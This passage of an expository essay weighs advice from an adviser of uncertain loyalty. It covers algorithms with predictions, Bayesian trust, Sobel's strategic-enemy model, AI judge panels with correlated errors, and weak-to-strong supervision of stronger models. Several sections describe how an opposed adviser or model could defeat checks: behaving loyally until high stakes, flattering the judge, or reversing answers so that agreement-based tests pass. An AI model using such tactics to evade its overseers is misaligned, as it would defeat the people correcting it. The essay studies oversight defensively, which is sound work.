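A trust of 0.9 gives a λ of one third, with limits of 1.33 and 4. A λ of 0.5 corresponds to a trust of 0.8. A skier who chooses a λ of 0.1 because it feels about right is acting as if her trust in the forecaster were 0.99.

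She could instead choose λ based on the most she can afford to pay. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii (2020) mention both approaches in *Algorithms with Predictions*, where someone confident in the forecast might choose a small λ and someone averse to risk a larger one. If she can't accept paying more than five times the best amount, λ has to be at least 0.25. At 0.25, she will pay at most 1.25 times the best amount when the forecast is right. People often know what loss would ruin them better than they know whether a stranger is honest. That seems the best reason for the family to start from a guarantee, then use whatever it knows about the adviser to choose among the settings whose worst loss it could survive.

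Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*. In their model, each piece of advice is bad with probability β, and an enemy who knows the whole future chooses the bad advice to do as much harm as possible. They prove guarantees for every value of β, so nobody has to estimate it first. Their general method, "drop or trust blindly", follows each piece of advice with a fixed probability and otherwise follows an ordinary algorithm.

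One of their tests is caching, in which a computer decides what to remove from a small, fast memory when it needs space. With room for 100 items and a trust probability of one half, the method fetches at most about 4 times as many items from slow memory as the best possible plan if all the advice is good, and about 21 times as many if it is all bad. Dallot and colleagues admit that the model suits long series of decisions better than single ones like ski rental. The model also draws the quality of each piece of advice separately, so for an adviser whose values never change, the two extremes of β matter more than the values between them.

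### An adviser who chooses his errors

The methods make different assumptions about a dishonest adviser. Dallot and colleagues criticise earlier models in which forecasts go wrong at random and at a fixed rate, because people then have a reason to test the forecaster for a while and rely on the result. The test is unreliable if his accuracy changes later, and a dishonest adviser can change it on purpose. A Bayesian can allow for deliberate errors, but only by assuming how a dishonest adviser behaves, for instance that he reverses every answer or lies when the stakes are high, and the weight will be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

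A worst-case guarantee doesn't need such a description. Suppose an adviser gives nine honest forecasts to earn the skier's confidence, then lies about the tenth. If she keeps λ at 0.5 regardless of his record, his earlier honesty gains him nothing, and she still pays at most three times the lowest possible amount for the tenth season.

The guarantee assumes that the adviser can affect only his forecasts. Zhao and colleagues leave open cases where a decision changes later information, or where people adapt their behaviour to the algorithm. They also found no general guarantee for advice a language model gives in free-form text. Someone would first have to turn the text into a definite prediction and specify how to measure its error.

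For the trustee and her adviser, the safe method may be the harder requirement to meet. The skier's plan of buying on day 100 has a guarantee that holds for every possible season, but the trustee is right on 70 per cent of proposals only on average. An adviser who chooses which proposals to bring can pick the kind she misreads, so she might be wrong about nearly all of them even if the family ignores his recommendations. The family would be safer with a fallback that doesn't depend on her judgment of each proposal, such as leaving the money in an insured savings account unless a proposal's possible losses fall within a written limit.

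## Setting the weights when reliability must be learned

A family that knows nothing about its adviser at first can learn about him as decisions accumulate. Some of his answers turn out right or wrong, and anyone can count how often he and the trustee agree. The trustee, or someone else who has sound motives but may know little about investment, then has to turn this evidence into weights, because the adviser would be judging his own work.

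### What checked answers reveal

Suppose the family starts with a trust of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and later finds out whether each answer was right. The adviser's skill is 0.95, and if he is dishonest he reverses every answer. One correct answer then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, which raises them to 76 to 1 and trust to almost 99 per cent. One wrong answer instead divides the initial odds by 19, which lowers trust to 17 per cent.

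An adviser who cheats less often is much harder to detect. One who reverses only 5 per cent of his answers is still right 90.5 per cent of the time. Each correct answer then multiplies the odds that an adviser is honest by 0.95/0.905, or about 1.05.

| What he does if his values are wrong | Trust after 1 correct answer | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses every answer | 98.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
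| Reverses half, with no pattern | 88.4% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| Reverses 5 per cent, with no pattern | 80.8% | 83.6% | 91.3% |
| Answers honestly whenever someone will check | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Even an honest adviser with this skill has only a 36 per cent chance of getting 20 consecutive answers right. In the third row, one wrong answer cancels about 13 right ones. Allowing for honest mistakes, the family would need roughly 230 checked decisions to become 99 per cent sure that an honest adviser is honest, which would take about 57 years at four proposals a year.

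The family should use its checks on the decisions with the most money at stake, preferably by paying for a second opinion before it acts. If a dishonest adviser would cheat only on the largest twentieth of decisions, one correct answer on such a decision again raises the odds from 4 to 76, as much as about 61 correct answers from the third row would.

But if the adviser can tell which decisions the family will check, the family learns nothing about his values by checking. Honest and dishonest advisers would give the same answers on those decisions, so trust stays at 0.8 after 20 correct answers or 2,000. The record is still good evidence of his skill, because he has to know the right answer to give it. The family may mistake this growing evidence of skill for evidence that he is honest.

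### An enemy who waits

In Sobel's model of credibility, an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend until a decision is important enough to make betraying the client worthwhile.

A simpler example has two decisions, the first with £10,000 at stake and the second with £100,000. The adviser never misreads a proposal, but he may be a friend or an enemy. A friend always tells the truth, while an enemy gains the amount at stake whenever the family acts on his lie. If he lies, the family finds out afterwards and ignores him from then on.

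If trust starts at 0.8, an enemy tells the truth about the first decision and lies about the second. His honest first answer leaves trust at 0.8, because a friend would also have told the truth. This is above the trustee's 0.7, so the family still follows the adviser and has a one-in-five chance of losing the £100,000. If the large decision came first, an enemy would lie at once, so a correct answer would prove that the adviser was a friend.

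With a starting trust of 0.5, the enemy can't simply wait for the second decision, because the family wouldn't follow him on it. In equilibrium, he tells the truth about the first decision 43 per cent of the time. A correct answer is evidence of honesty only because some enemies lie at this stage, and it raises trust to exactly 0.7, at which point the family is indifferent between him and the trustee. The family then follows him on the second decision one time in ten, which makes waiting worth no more to him than taking the £10,000 now.

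Sobel also uses the theory to explain why long relationships can work without binding contracts. Suppose the adviser earns £2,000 for each decision and expects to advise on 20 more. If the family would dismiss him for cheating, even an enemy won't cheat for less than £40,000. With only five decisions left, he would lose only £10,000 in fees, so the family should be more careful as he nears retirement.

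Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) study a spy who hides what she knows until her target becomes careless. An adviser might similarly hide his skill so that the family sets limits suited to a less capable man.

Trust can also rise and fall repeatedly. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a sender who admits poor quality while trust is below a lower threshold, starts lying about it once trust reaches an upper one, and stops when trust falls below the lower one again. Between the thresholds, he continues as before. If the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.9, an adviser with a trust of 0.75 could currently be honest or lying, and the family would need to know which threshold trust last crossed to tell which.

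Governments face this choice when they deceive others. Using a double agent or a cracked code risks exposing it, so *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) models when to use such a resource and when to save it for something more important. People in experiments also protect their credibility. In *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), leaders often stood to gain more than their followers from a joint investment, but they sometimes held back advice to invest that could have earned them money.

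For the family, this casts doubt on the common practice of starting an adviser on small decisions and moving him up to larger ones. Small decisions test his skill well, but they don't test his loyalty, because an enemy would act loyally until he was put in charge of the decision he was waiting for.

### Estimating skill from votes alone

Often nobody learns the right answer. If the family turns down a fund, it may never find out how the money would have done, but it still has a record of how the judges voted.

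With two judges, that record isn't enough. If they make mistakes independently and are right with probabilities p and r, the share of questions on which they agree, a, satisfies

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2r − 1).

The trustee at 0.7 and the adviser at his usual effective reliability of 0.86 agree on 64.4 per cent of questions. A trustee at 0.86 and an adviser at 0.7 would agree equally often, as would a trustee at 0.644 and an infallible adviser.

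A third judge almost solves the problem. Suppose the trustee's sister votes too, and the sisters agree with each other on 58 per cent of questions and with the adviser on 64.4 per cent. Writing c for 2a − 1, the three agreement rates give

(2r − 1)² = c(trustee, adviser) × c(sister, adviser) / c(trustee, sister) = 0.288 × 0.288 / 0.16 = 0.518.

So 2r − 1 is either 0.72 or −0.72, and the adviser is right either 86 or 14 per cent of the time. In the second case, each sister is right only 30 per cent of the time. The votes fit both cases equally well, but the family can tell which is true if it knows that the trustee is right more often than wrong.

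Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Condorcet*, give a general method for three or more voters. It first rates each voter by how often they agreed with the majority. It then uses those ratings to calculate how likely each answer is to be right, and rates each voter again by the average probability that their votes were right. It repeats these last two steps until the ratings stop changing.

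Their worked example has five voters, with skills of 0.46, 0.54, 0.92, 0.20 and 0.92, and ten issues. The last voter is right on all ten issues, but the majority is right on only six. Scored by agreement with the majority, the last voter gets 0.6, below the 0.7 of the voter whose true skill is 0.46. After repeated correction, the last voter's rating rises to 0.91, and the rating of the voter who is usually wrong falls to 0.18, which gives that voter a negative weight. The weighted vote is then right on all ten issues.

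Baharad and colleagues also ran simulations in which skills ranged evenly from 0 to 1. The only condition was that a unanimous vote was more likely to be right than wrong. Simple majority was right about 70 per cent of the time, however many people voted. With a record of 100 issues and enough voters, their method reached 94 per cent, an advantage of about 25 percentage points. With only ten issues, the advantage was about 15 points. Most of the remaining errors came from runs in which the method got every issue wrong.

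They assume that the voters share an interest in finding the truth, but a dishonest adviser doesn't share it. He can vote with the sisters on routine proposals to earn weight that he can use later. Occasional cheating is also hard to detect from votes. An honest adviser with a skill of 0.95 agrees with the trustee on 68 per cent of questions. If he reversed 5 per cent of his answers, he would agree with her on 66.2 per cent. It would take about 2,700 decisions for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

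### When the weak judge sets the weights

The trustee may be a poor judge of investments but still good enough to weight the advisers. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, study an imperfect judge who never learns the right answers. She estimates each expert's skill from how often she expects to agree with them and turns the estimates into log-odds weights.

In their example, five experts are right 60, 60, 60, 70 and 90 per cent of the time. With the correct weights, the best expert decides alone and the group is right 90.0 per cent of the time. With equal weights, it is right 82 per cent of the time. A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time rates the best expert at 58 per cent and the three worst at 52. Her weights allow the other four to outvote the best expert if they all agree, but this rarely happens, and the group is still right 89.8 per cent of the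 time. She would need to be right more than 96.2 per cent of the time for her weights to let the best expert always decide alone.

In the equation for agreement rates, her own errors shrink every expert's lead over a coin toss by the same factor, 2p − 1, which is 0.2 when her accuracy p is 0.6. She does so well because she still ranks the experts correctly, even though she underestimates them all. If her accuracy falls below one half, the factor becomes negative and she gives the most weight to the worst experts. In this example, a judge who is right 40 per cent of the time makes the group right 10 per cent of the time. Abramowitz and Mattei's simulations show the same sharp change at one half, which is sharper when the experts differ more in skill.

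This favours giving the job to someone loyal. An opposed judge with a skill of 0.95 gives the right answer 5 per cent of the time, and the group he weights would again be right only 10 per cent of the time. A loyal judge with a skill of 0.6 does almost as well as a perfect one.

She does have to be careful when comparing the experts with herself. If the trustee marks the adviser's answers against her own, he scores 64.4 per cent, and she may conclude that he is worse than she is at 70. She would reach that conclusion about any fallible adviser whose mistakes are independent of hers, because her own errors count against him. The correction is

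r = (a + p − 1) / (2p − 1),

which gives (0.644 + 0.7 − 1)/0.4 = 0.86. It depends heavily on her estimate of her own skill. If she thinks she is right 65 per cent of the time, she rates him at 98 per cent, and if she thinks 75, at 79.

If an adviser agrees with her on more than 70 per cent of questions over a long record, his errors aren't independent of hers. He shares her mistakes or is telling her what she wants to hear. But a flatterer who knew this could agree with her on exactly 70 per cent, and the formula would put his accuracy at 100 per cent.

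Abramowitz and Mattei leave correlated errors and strategic experts to later work. In their model, each expert has a fixed chance of being right, whatever weight the judge gives them. Values are represented only as part of that chance, so the model can't represent an expert who earns a large weight by being right and then misuses it.

Using several weak judges doesn't always help. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that averaging the judges' weights gives the best rule if their errors cancel, so that the geometric mean of their estimated odds for each expert is correct. Judges who all underestimate good experts, as the trustee does, don't meet that condition.

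### Why equal weights often win

For numerical estimates, simple averages are often more accurate than averages with weights carefully estimated from past data, as in Clemen and Winkler's growth forecasts. Forecasters call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. The usual explanation is that a short record gives inaccurate weights, and these errors reduce accuracy by more than the best weights would improve it.

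Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, work out when this happens. Under conditions that favour estimation, learned weights do better than a simple average of m forecasts only if

(average's squared error − best weights' squared error) / best weights' squared error > (m − 1)/T,

where T is the number of past forecasts. With three forecasters and 40 past quarters, the best weights must offer a gain of more than 5 per cent. Elliott and Liao tested 6,648 groups of three from a long-running survey of American professional forecasters. On new data, equal weights won in about half of the groups. The forecasters were about equally accurate and their errors moved together, so even perfect weights had little to offer.

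The trustee and her adviser are not so evenly matched. Suppose the trustee's valuations are typically off by £40,000 and the adviser's by £20,000, their errors are independent, and each sale price also varies unpredictably by about £20,000. The best weights then have a squared error a fifth lower than an equal split. By the formula, learned weights beat an equal split after about four sales, although the formula is only a rough guide for so short a record. If the typical errors were £21,000 and £20,000, it would take about 1,220 sales. The puzzle is therefore a good reason to weight similar advisers equally, but a weak reason to give the trustee half the say.

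The family might gain more by correcting the combined estimate than by adjusting the weights. In *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, Liu and Vasnev (2026) return to Bates and Granger's original example, two forecasts of airline traffic in 1953. The better forecast had a mean squared error of 188, and averaging the two reduced it to 150. But the average tended to miss in the same direction month after month. Adding half of the previous month's error to each new combined forecast reduced the mean squared error to 103, a larger improvement than averaging had produced.

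Liu and Vasnev find that, on the American survey, a correction of about one half is a good starting point and makes estimated weights much more competitive with simple averages. Most of the benefit disappears for forecasts a year ahead. The same correction would remove part of an adviser's slant if he slanted his valuations in the same direction each time and the family sold houses often enough. It wouldn't help with an adviser who values the first nine houses honestly and then misvalues the tenth on purpose.

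### Weighting AI judges without known answers

Developers often use language models to grade the answers of other models, and they combine several judges because any one may be unreliable. Human-graded answers are scarce, so several methods from 2026 learn the judges' weights from their scores alone.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) adapts a technique that examiners use to estimate students' ability from their test answers. It jointly estimates each item's quality and how sharply each judge's ratings rise with quality, so a judge that rates at random gets almost no weight. Ahn tested the method on 100 random panels of five AI judges, measuring how closely the combined scores' ranking of items matched that of human ratings (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation).

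| Benchmark | Plain average, 50 items | AGORA, 50 items | Plain average, all items | AGORA, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.518 | 0.545 | 0.543 | 0.568 |
| Dialogue | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.703 | 0.729 |
| Translation | 0.441 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 0.439 |

The gains are small but consistent. Ahn also proves that when judges are nearly equal in reliability, the number of items needed to beat the plain average falls with the square of the differences between them, so doubling the differences cuts the number needed to a quarter. This result fits the forecasting puzzle. But the model requires every judge's ratings to rise with quality, so it cannot give an opposed judge a negative weight.

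*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) weights each judge by its agreement with the rest of the panel, and each question by how well it separates the models under test. On 13 models whose true order was known, a plain average of the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with that order. The correlation rose to 0.92 with weighted judges, 0.94 with weighted questions, and 0.95 with both.

Agreement is especially useful for detecting judges that are simply broken. Apartsin and Aperstein added three such judges to a panel of four: one gave random scores, one gave the same score every time, and one gave high scores to bad answers. The plain average's correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.238 to 0.126. Agreement weighting gave all three almost no weight and brought the correlation back to 0.228. It also worked with six random judges. But when five judges with the same systematic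 error were combined with four good ones, the five received all the weight and the ranking was reversed. Apartsin and Aperstein recommend using judges from different companies to keep errors independent, though such judges can still share mistakes.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that agreement between judges can't solve this problem by itself. In their simplest case, the judges' scores depend on an answer's quality and on something irrelevant, such as its length. Both can make the judges agree, and even with unlimited data, more than one way of dividing the scores between quality and length can fit equally well.

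They deliberately change the irrelevant feature, rewriting answers to be shorter or better formatted while trying to keep the content the same, and have the same judges score both versions. Any consistent change in a judge's score is then a response to the rewriting. The method reduces the influence of these changes and favours combinations of judges that still distinguish between different answers.

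On 12 datasets, Shin and Sala compared this with the best existing method for each. Error on scoring tasks was 7.4 per cent lower on average and 26.8 per cent lower at most. Accuracy on yes/no and preference tasks was 2.2 percentage points higher on average and 5.3 points higher at most, though on one dataset an older method did slightly better. Shin and Sala needed no known answers to make the rewrites, but they used a validation set to choose among them and to tune the method. The rewrites must also leave quality unchanged, which is hard to guarantee.

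The family could test its adviser in a similar way. It could show him pairs of closely matched funds and decide by coin toss which fund in each pair pays him commission. If he recommends 80 per cent of the funds that pay him and 50 per cent of those that don't, the family can conclude that commission is affecting his advice, even without knowing which funds are good. The test fails if he realises what it is for.

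### An error that every judge shares

Suppose that all the judges, when they try to find the right answer, look for the one that sounds prudent, and that this answer is right on 80 per cent of questions. A method that learns from votes would then estimate how often each judge finds the prudent-sounding answer, and it could rate the adviser at 95 per cent. If his mistakes are unrelated to whether the prudent-sounding answer is right, his real accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 77 per cent. The votes would be the same whether the prudent-sounding answer was always right or never right, so adding judges and questions would make the 95 per cent estimate more precise but no closer to his real accuracy.

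Checking answers can reveal the difference. Ten questions chosen at random have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one where the prudent answer is wrong. If the prudent answer is wrong on only 2 per cent of questions, about 150 checks are needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

When a method weights judges by how often they agree, a shared value can do more damage than a shared mistake. Suppose five advisers from one firm all recommend whatever pays the firm most, which is unrelated to what is good for the family. Each identifies the profitable answer 95 per cent of the time, so any two of them agree on 90.5 per cent of questions. The trustee agrees with each of them on only 50 per cent. The method would give nearly all the weight to the advisers, although only the trustee's answers contain any information about the family's interests.

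If the trustee sets the weights herself, the same figures lead to the opposite result. Each adviser agrees with her 50 per cent of the time, so her formula gives each a reliability of (0.5 + 0.7 − 1)/0.4, or one half, and therefore a weight of zero. She would need about 50 questions to distinguish these advisers, with reasonable confidence, from one who is right on 86 per cent of questions and agrees with her on 64 per cent.

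## What experiments with AI judges and supervisors show

The family sees a few proposals a year and often never learns which answer was right. Researchers can give AI models thousands of questions with known answers, so they can measure things the family has to guess, such as how often two judges share a mistake. They can also pair a weak model with a strong one and vary the capability gap. In most of these experiments the stronger model has no reason to mislead, like an adviser whom the family knows to be honest, so the results are better evidence about skill than about values.

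### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On Stanford's Helm, a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

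How often two judges give the same answer when both are wrong is a different measure from the correlation between their errors, which depends on whether they go wrong on the same questions. On a yes/no question, two judges who are both wrong always give the same answer. With more options, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right if they tend to pick the same wrong one. Suppose two models are each right 70 per cent of the time on four-option questions, and go wrong independently. If they match a third of the time when both are wrong, as they would by chance, 5.8 per cent of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they match 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, the figure rises to 9.9 per cent.

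More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. On Helm, according to Kim and colleagues' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same answer about 74 per cent of the time when both are wrong. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points. On the other leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing an underlying design about 8, while the same difference in accuracy added 5.

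*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that the mistakes of leading models became more similar as the models became more capable. Its measure of similarity allows for agreement by chance. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions if their mistakes were independent. If the actual figure is 91 per cent, they score 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. The paper's full measure also takes account of which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

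A panel of AI judges is less useful when its members make the same errors. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best model was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

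Even with access to the correct answers, the weighting methods Kohli tried closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) had more success in *JudgeMoE*, where learning a separate set of weights for each item beat weighting six small judges equally.

Kohli's judges were near equals, with error rates between 28 and 36 per cent. The best evidence on pairing a weak judge with a strong one comes from Hossain and colleagues. Their main panel of ten judges, made up of five small models with two prompts each, was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. They also tested six leading models on the same task, which was to choose the better of two replies. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one.

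The weak judge's weight depends heavily on how correlated the two judges' errors are. On a shared set of 400 questions, the small models were right 66 per cent of the time on average and the leading ones 89 per cent. For a pair with those accuracies, the weak judge's log-odds weight is 0.66 if errors are independent and 0.49 if their correlation is 0.07, but it would be −0.64 if the correlation were 0.42. When the two judges disagree, the strong judge is right 82 per cent of the time at a correlation of 0.07 and 96 per cent at 0.42.

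Part of this contrast comes from the difference in error rates. The weak judge makes many mistakes that the strong one doesn't, so the correlation between their errors can't exceed 0.49 for this pair. But 0.07 is low even against that limit, so a weak model can be a more independent check on a strong one than another strong model would be.

But a weak judge's vote doesn't deserve equal weight just because it is independent. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to the six leading ones, the effective number of judges roughly doubled, from 1.88 to 3.83, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. A panel of just three leading models reached 93.3 per cent. On a second data set, about the safety of replies, the leading models were right only 68 per cent of the time and the small ones 65 per cent, and the mixed panel did best, at 71.3 per cent.

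People often try to avoid shared mistakes by choosing judges from different companies or model families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models from five families. They measured false agreement, or how often two models accept the same false claim, using probes rather than the models' written answers. Probes are simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally and predict whether a claim is true.

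Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent of false claims. With another kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

Much of the overlap between two judges' errors would exist even if the errors were uncorrelated. The rate of false agreement is the product of the two error rates plus a part due to correlation. When Gorbett and colleagues kept only the three model families with more than one model, each part was 4.9 per cent for pairs within a family. For pairs across families, the correlated part fell to 3.8 per cent, while the independent part was 5.1 per cent. A more accurate second judge reduces both parts, so accuracy is usually a better reason for choosing a judge than its family. The models ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion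 parameters, so the pairs include both near equals and very unequal models.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without knowing the correct answers, that two models share an error. They show each model a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they share a mistake, because one of the claims must be false. But a judge that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one passes the test, so an opposed adviser who reverses every answer would pass too.

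### When a weaker model marks a stronger one

AI developers often have one model grade another's answers. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model, the judge, as the answer key for others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated more accurate models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

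The trustee would make the same error if she marked the adviser against her own opinions without correcting for her own mistakes. The adviser would gain marks by copying her opinions and lose marks for being right when she was wrong.

Judges that can accept answers different from their own show a similar bias. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from other models. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small model from its own family as 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 per cent. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model was right 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent. Across all nine judges, models that made mistakes like the judge's got higher marks, even after they adjusted for the models' true accuracy.

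### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

A weak judge can also help train a more capable model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested whether people could train AI systems more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new questions, on which it made many mistakes. They trained a much larger model on those labels and, for comparison, trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers.

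They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

share recovered = (accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model reaches 75 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels and 90 per cent when trained on correct ones, the strong model has recovered half the gap between 60 and 90 per cent. It would recover none of that gap if it just copied the weak model's answers.

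The strong models nearly always did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the task. On 22 sets of yes/no language questions, the largest models often recovered more than half the gap, but about 25 per cent with the smallest supervisor. On chess puzzles, the strong models could recover more than 40 per cent when the gap was small, but close to zero with the weakest supervisors. In reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer, they usually recovered only about 10 per cent.

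Reward modelling is the task closest to teaching a model what people want, so its poor result is discouraging. The better results on language questions may also overstate how well the method works. Burns and colleagues point out that their models had already been trained on a great deal of human writing on such subjects, whereas a future system might have knowledge that no human text contains.

### How much weight the strong model's own answers get

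Burns and colleagues improved the language results by letting the strong model partly teach itself. For each yes/no question, they trained it towards a blend of the two models' answers:

target = (1 − α) × (weak model's probability of yes) + α × (strong model's own answer)

The strong model's own answer counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, with the cut-off chosen so that half the answers in each batch were yes. The weight α started at zero and rose over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest strong models and 0.5 for the others.

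With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, the blend raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. For smaller strong models, it did slightly worse than training on the weak labels alone. This fits weighted voting, in which an honest adviser should get more weight the further his competence exceeds the judge's. But Burns and colleagues used only two values of α, chosen by the strong model's size, so their results don't give a formula for the best α at a given gap.

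To see how much α matters, suppose the weak model gives "yes" an 80 per cent probability and the strong model's own answer is "no".

| α | Target probability of yes | Whose answer the target favours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | weak model's |
| 0.2 | 64% | weak model's |
| 0.5 | 40% | strong model's |
| 0.75 | 20% | strong model's |

Once α reaches 0.5, the weak model can at best tie in a disagreement, even if it is completely certain. At 0.2, it wins whenever it gives its answer a probability above 62.5 per cent. Setting α at 0.5 or more is therefore close to giving the strong model a majority of the votes, although that model's answers also change as it learns from other questions.

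In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) set α at 0.2 because they trained on small batches of examples, where the strong model's self-teaching can be unstable, and wanted the supervisor's labels to dominate. The blend still helped slightly. Their α differs from that of Burns and colleagues for practical training reasons, so neither value is an estimate of how much weight a strong judge deserves.

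Yao and colleagues mainly proposed a different way of learning from the weak labels. Standard training heavily penalises the strong model for ruling out any answer to which its supervisor gives some probability. They reversed the two models' roles in the penalty, so that the strong model concentrates on answers to which its supervisor gives high probability. In one family of models, this beat the standard penalty in all 12 comparisons. They also proved that, under strong assumptions, the strong model improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

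That theorem would be dangerous for a family to apply to an adviser of uncertain loyalty. It assumes that the strong model can give the right answers and that training fits it to the supervisor's labels as closely as possible. An adviser working against the family disagrees with the trustee more often than an honest one does, and his disagreements are mostly harmful.

The blend has the same weakness, because a high α would reinforce the strong model's answers even if the model had deliberately reversed them. Burns and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could tell that their strong models were departing from the supervisor's mistakes. A supervisor without those answers would see only that the model disagreed with it.

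### Using the strong model's answers only where it is likely to be right

A single α applies the same weight to every question, although a strong model may know some subjects much better than others. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained the strong model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. When it predicted a more than 80 per cent chance of being correct, they used its own answer as the label. Otherwise, they used the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

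The tests used questions about science (SciQ), short passages (BoolQ) and everyday situations (CosmosQA). The strong model had 14 billion parameters. Its supervisor was either GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) or a more capable model with 1.8 billion parameters. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Questions | Supervisor | Supervisor alone | Weak labels only | Blend with α | Selective method | Correct labels |
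|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| SciQ | 1.8B model | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| BoolQ | 1.8B model | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| CosmosQA | 1.8B model | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

The selective method did best in every row, but it recovered only 15 per cent of the gap on BoolQ with the weaker supervisor. In that case, the blend left the strong model less accurate than GPT-2, so a wide gap does not guarantee that a high α will help. Perhaps the strong model's early answers on those questions were too poor to learn from.

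Lang and colleagues needed correct answers from other data sets to teach the strong model to recognize when it was likely to be right. Their method resembles the arrangement in which the adviser passes the questions he can't answer to the trustee. Both depend on the adviser's honesty about what he knows, and an opposed adviser would claim to know the answers he most wanted to control.

Another option is to use only some of the weak labels. Burns and colleagues tried keeping those the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were only around 60 per cent accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70 to 80 per cent. *DC-W2S* (2026) describes a more elaborate way to select the most useful weak labels for training models that check reasoning in biology.

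### Why wrong labels can teach right answers

A student can learn to beat its teacher from the teacher's own answers, partly because random mistakes average out. Suppose the trustee labels 25 proposals of the same kind and is right about each with probability 0.7. If her mistakes are random, the majority of her labels is right about 98 per cent of the time, and a student that recognises that the 25 belong together can learn the right rule from them. But if the trustee misjudges that kind of proposal every time, all 25 labels will be wrong and the student will learn her mistake.

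This helps explain why the student's pre-training matters so much, since the student must already be able to group the examples correctly. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a strong student can surpass its supervisor if pre-training has brought it close enough to the right solution. In the paper's theoretical setting, the student improves at first and then levels off at a limit set by the supervisor's bias, which more labels from the weak supervisor would not remove.

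Burns and colleagues saw a similar but worse effect in practice. When the gap between the strong model and its supervisor was large, the strong model often improved early in training, then declined as it began to copy its supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the language questions and 5 in reward modelling, but choosing that moment requires knowing the correct answers. The blend with α reduced the problem on the language questions.

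A shortage of labels can even help the student. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), teacher and student are simple statistical models of the same kind, so the student has no advantage in ability. It can still do better than the teacher because it sees too few of the teacher's answers to reproduce the teacher exactly. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited labels, a student that fitted them perfectly would become a copy of the teacher.

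In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, a theoretical study of simple two-layer networks, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) find that in the best case the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's. Halving the teacher's error would then cut the student's to a quarter. Under other conditions, they find a smaller improvement or none.

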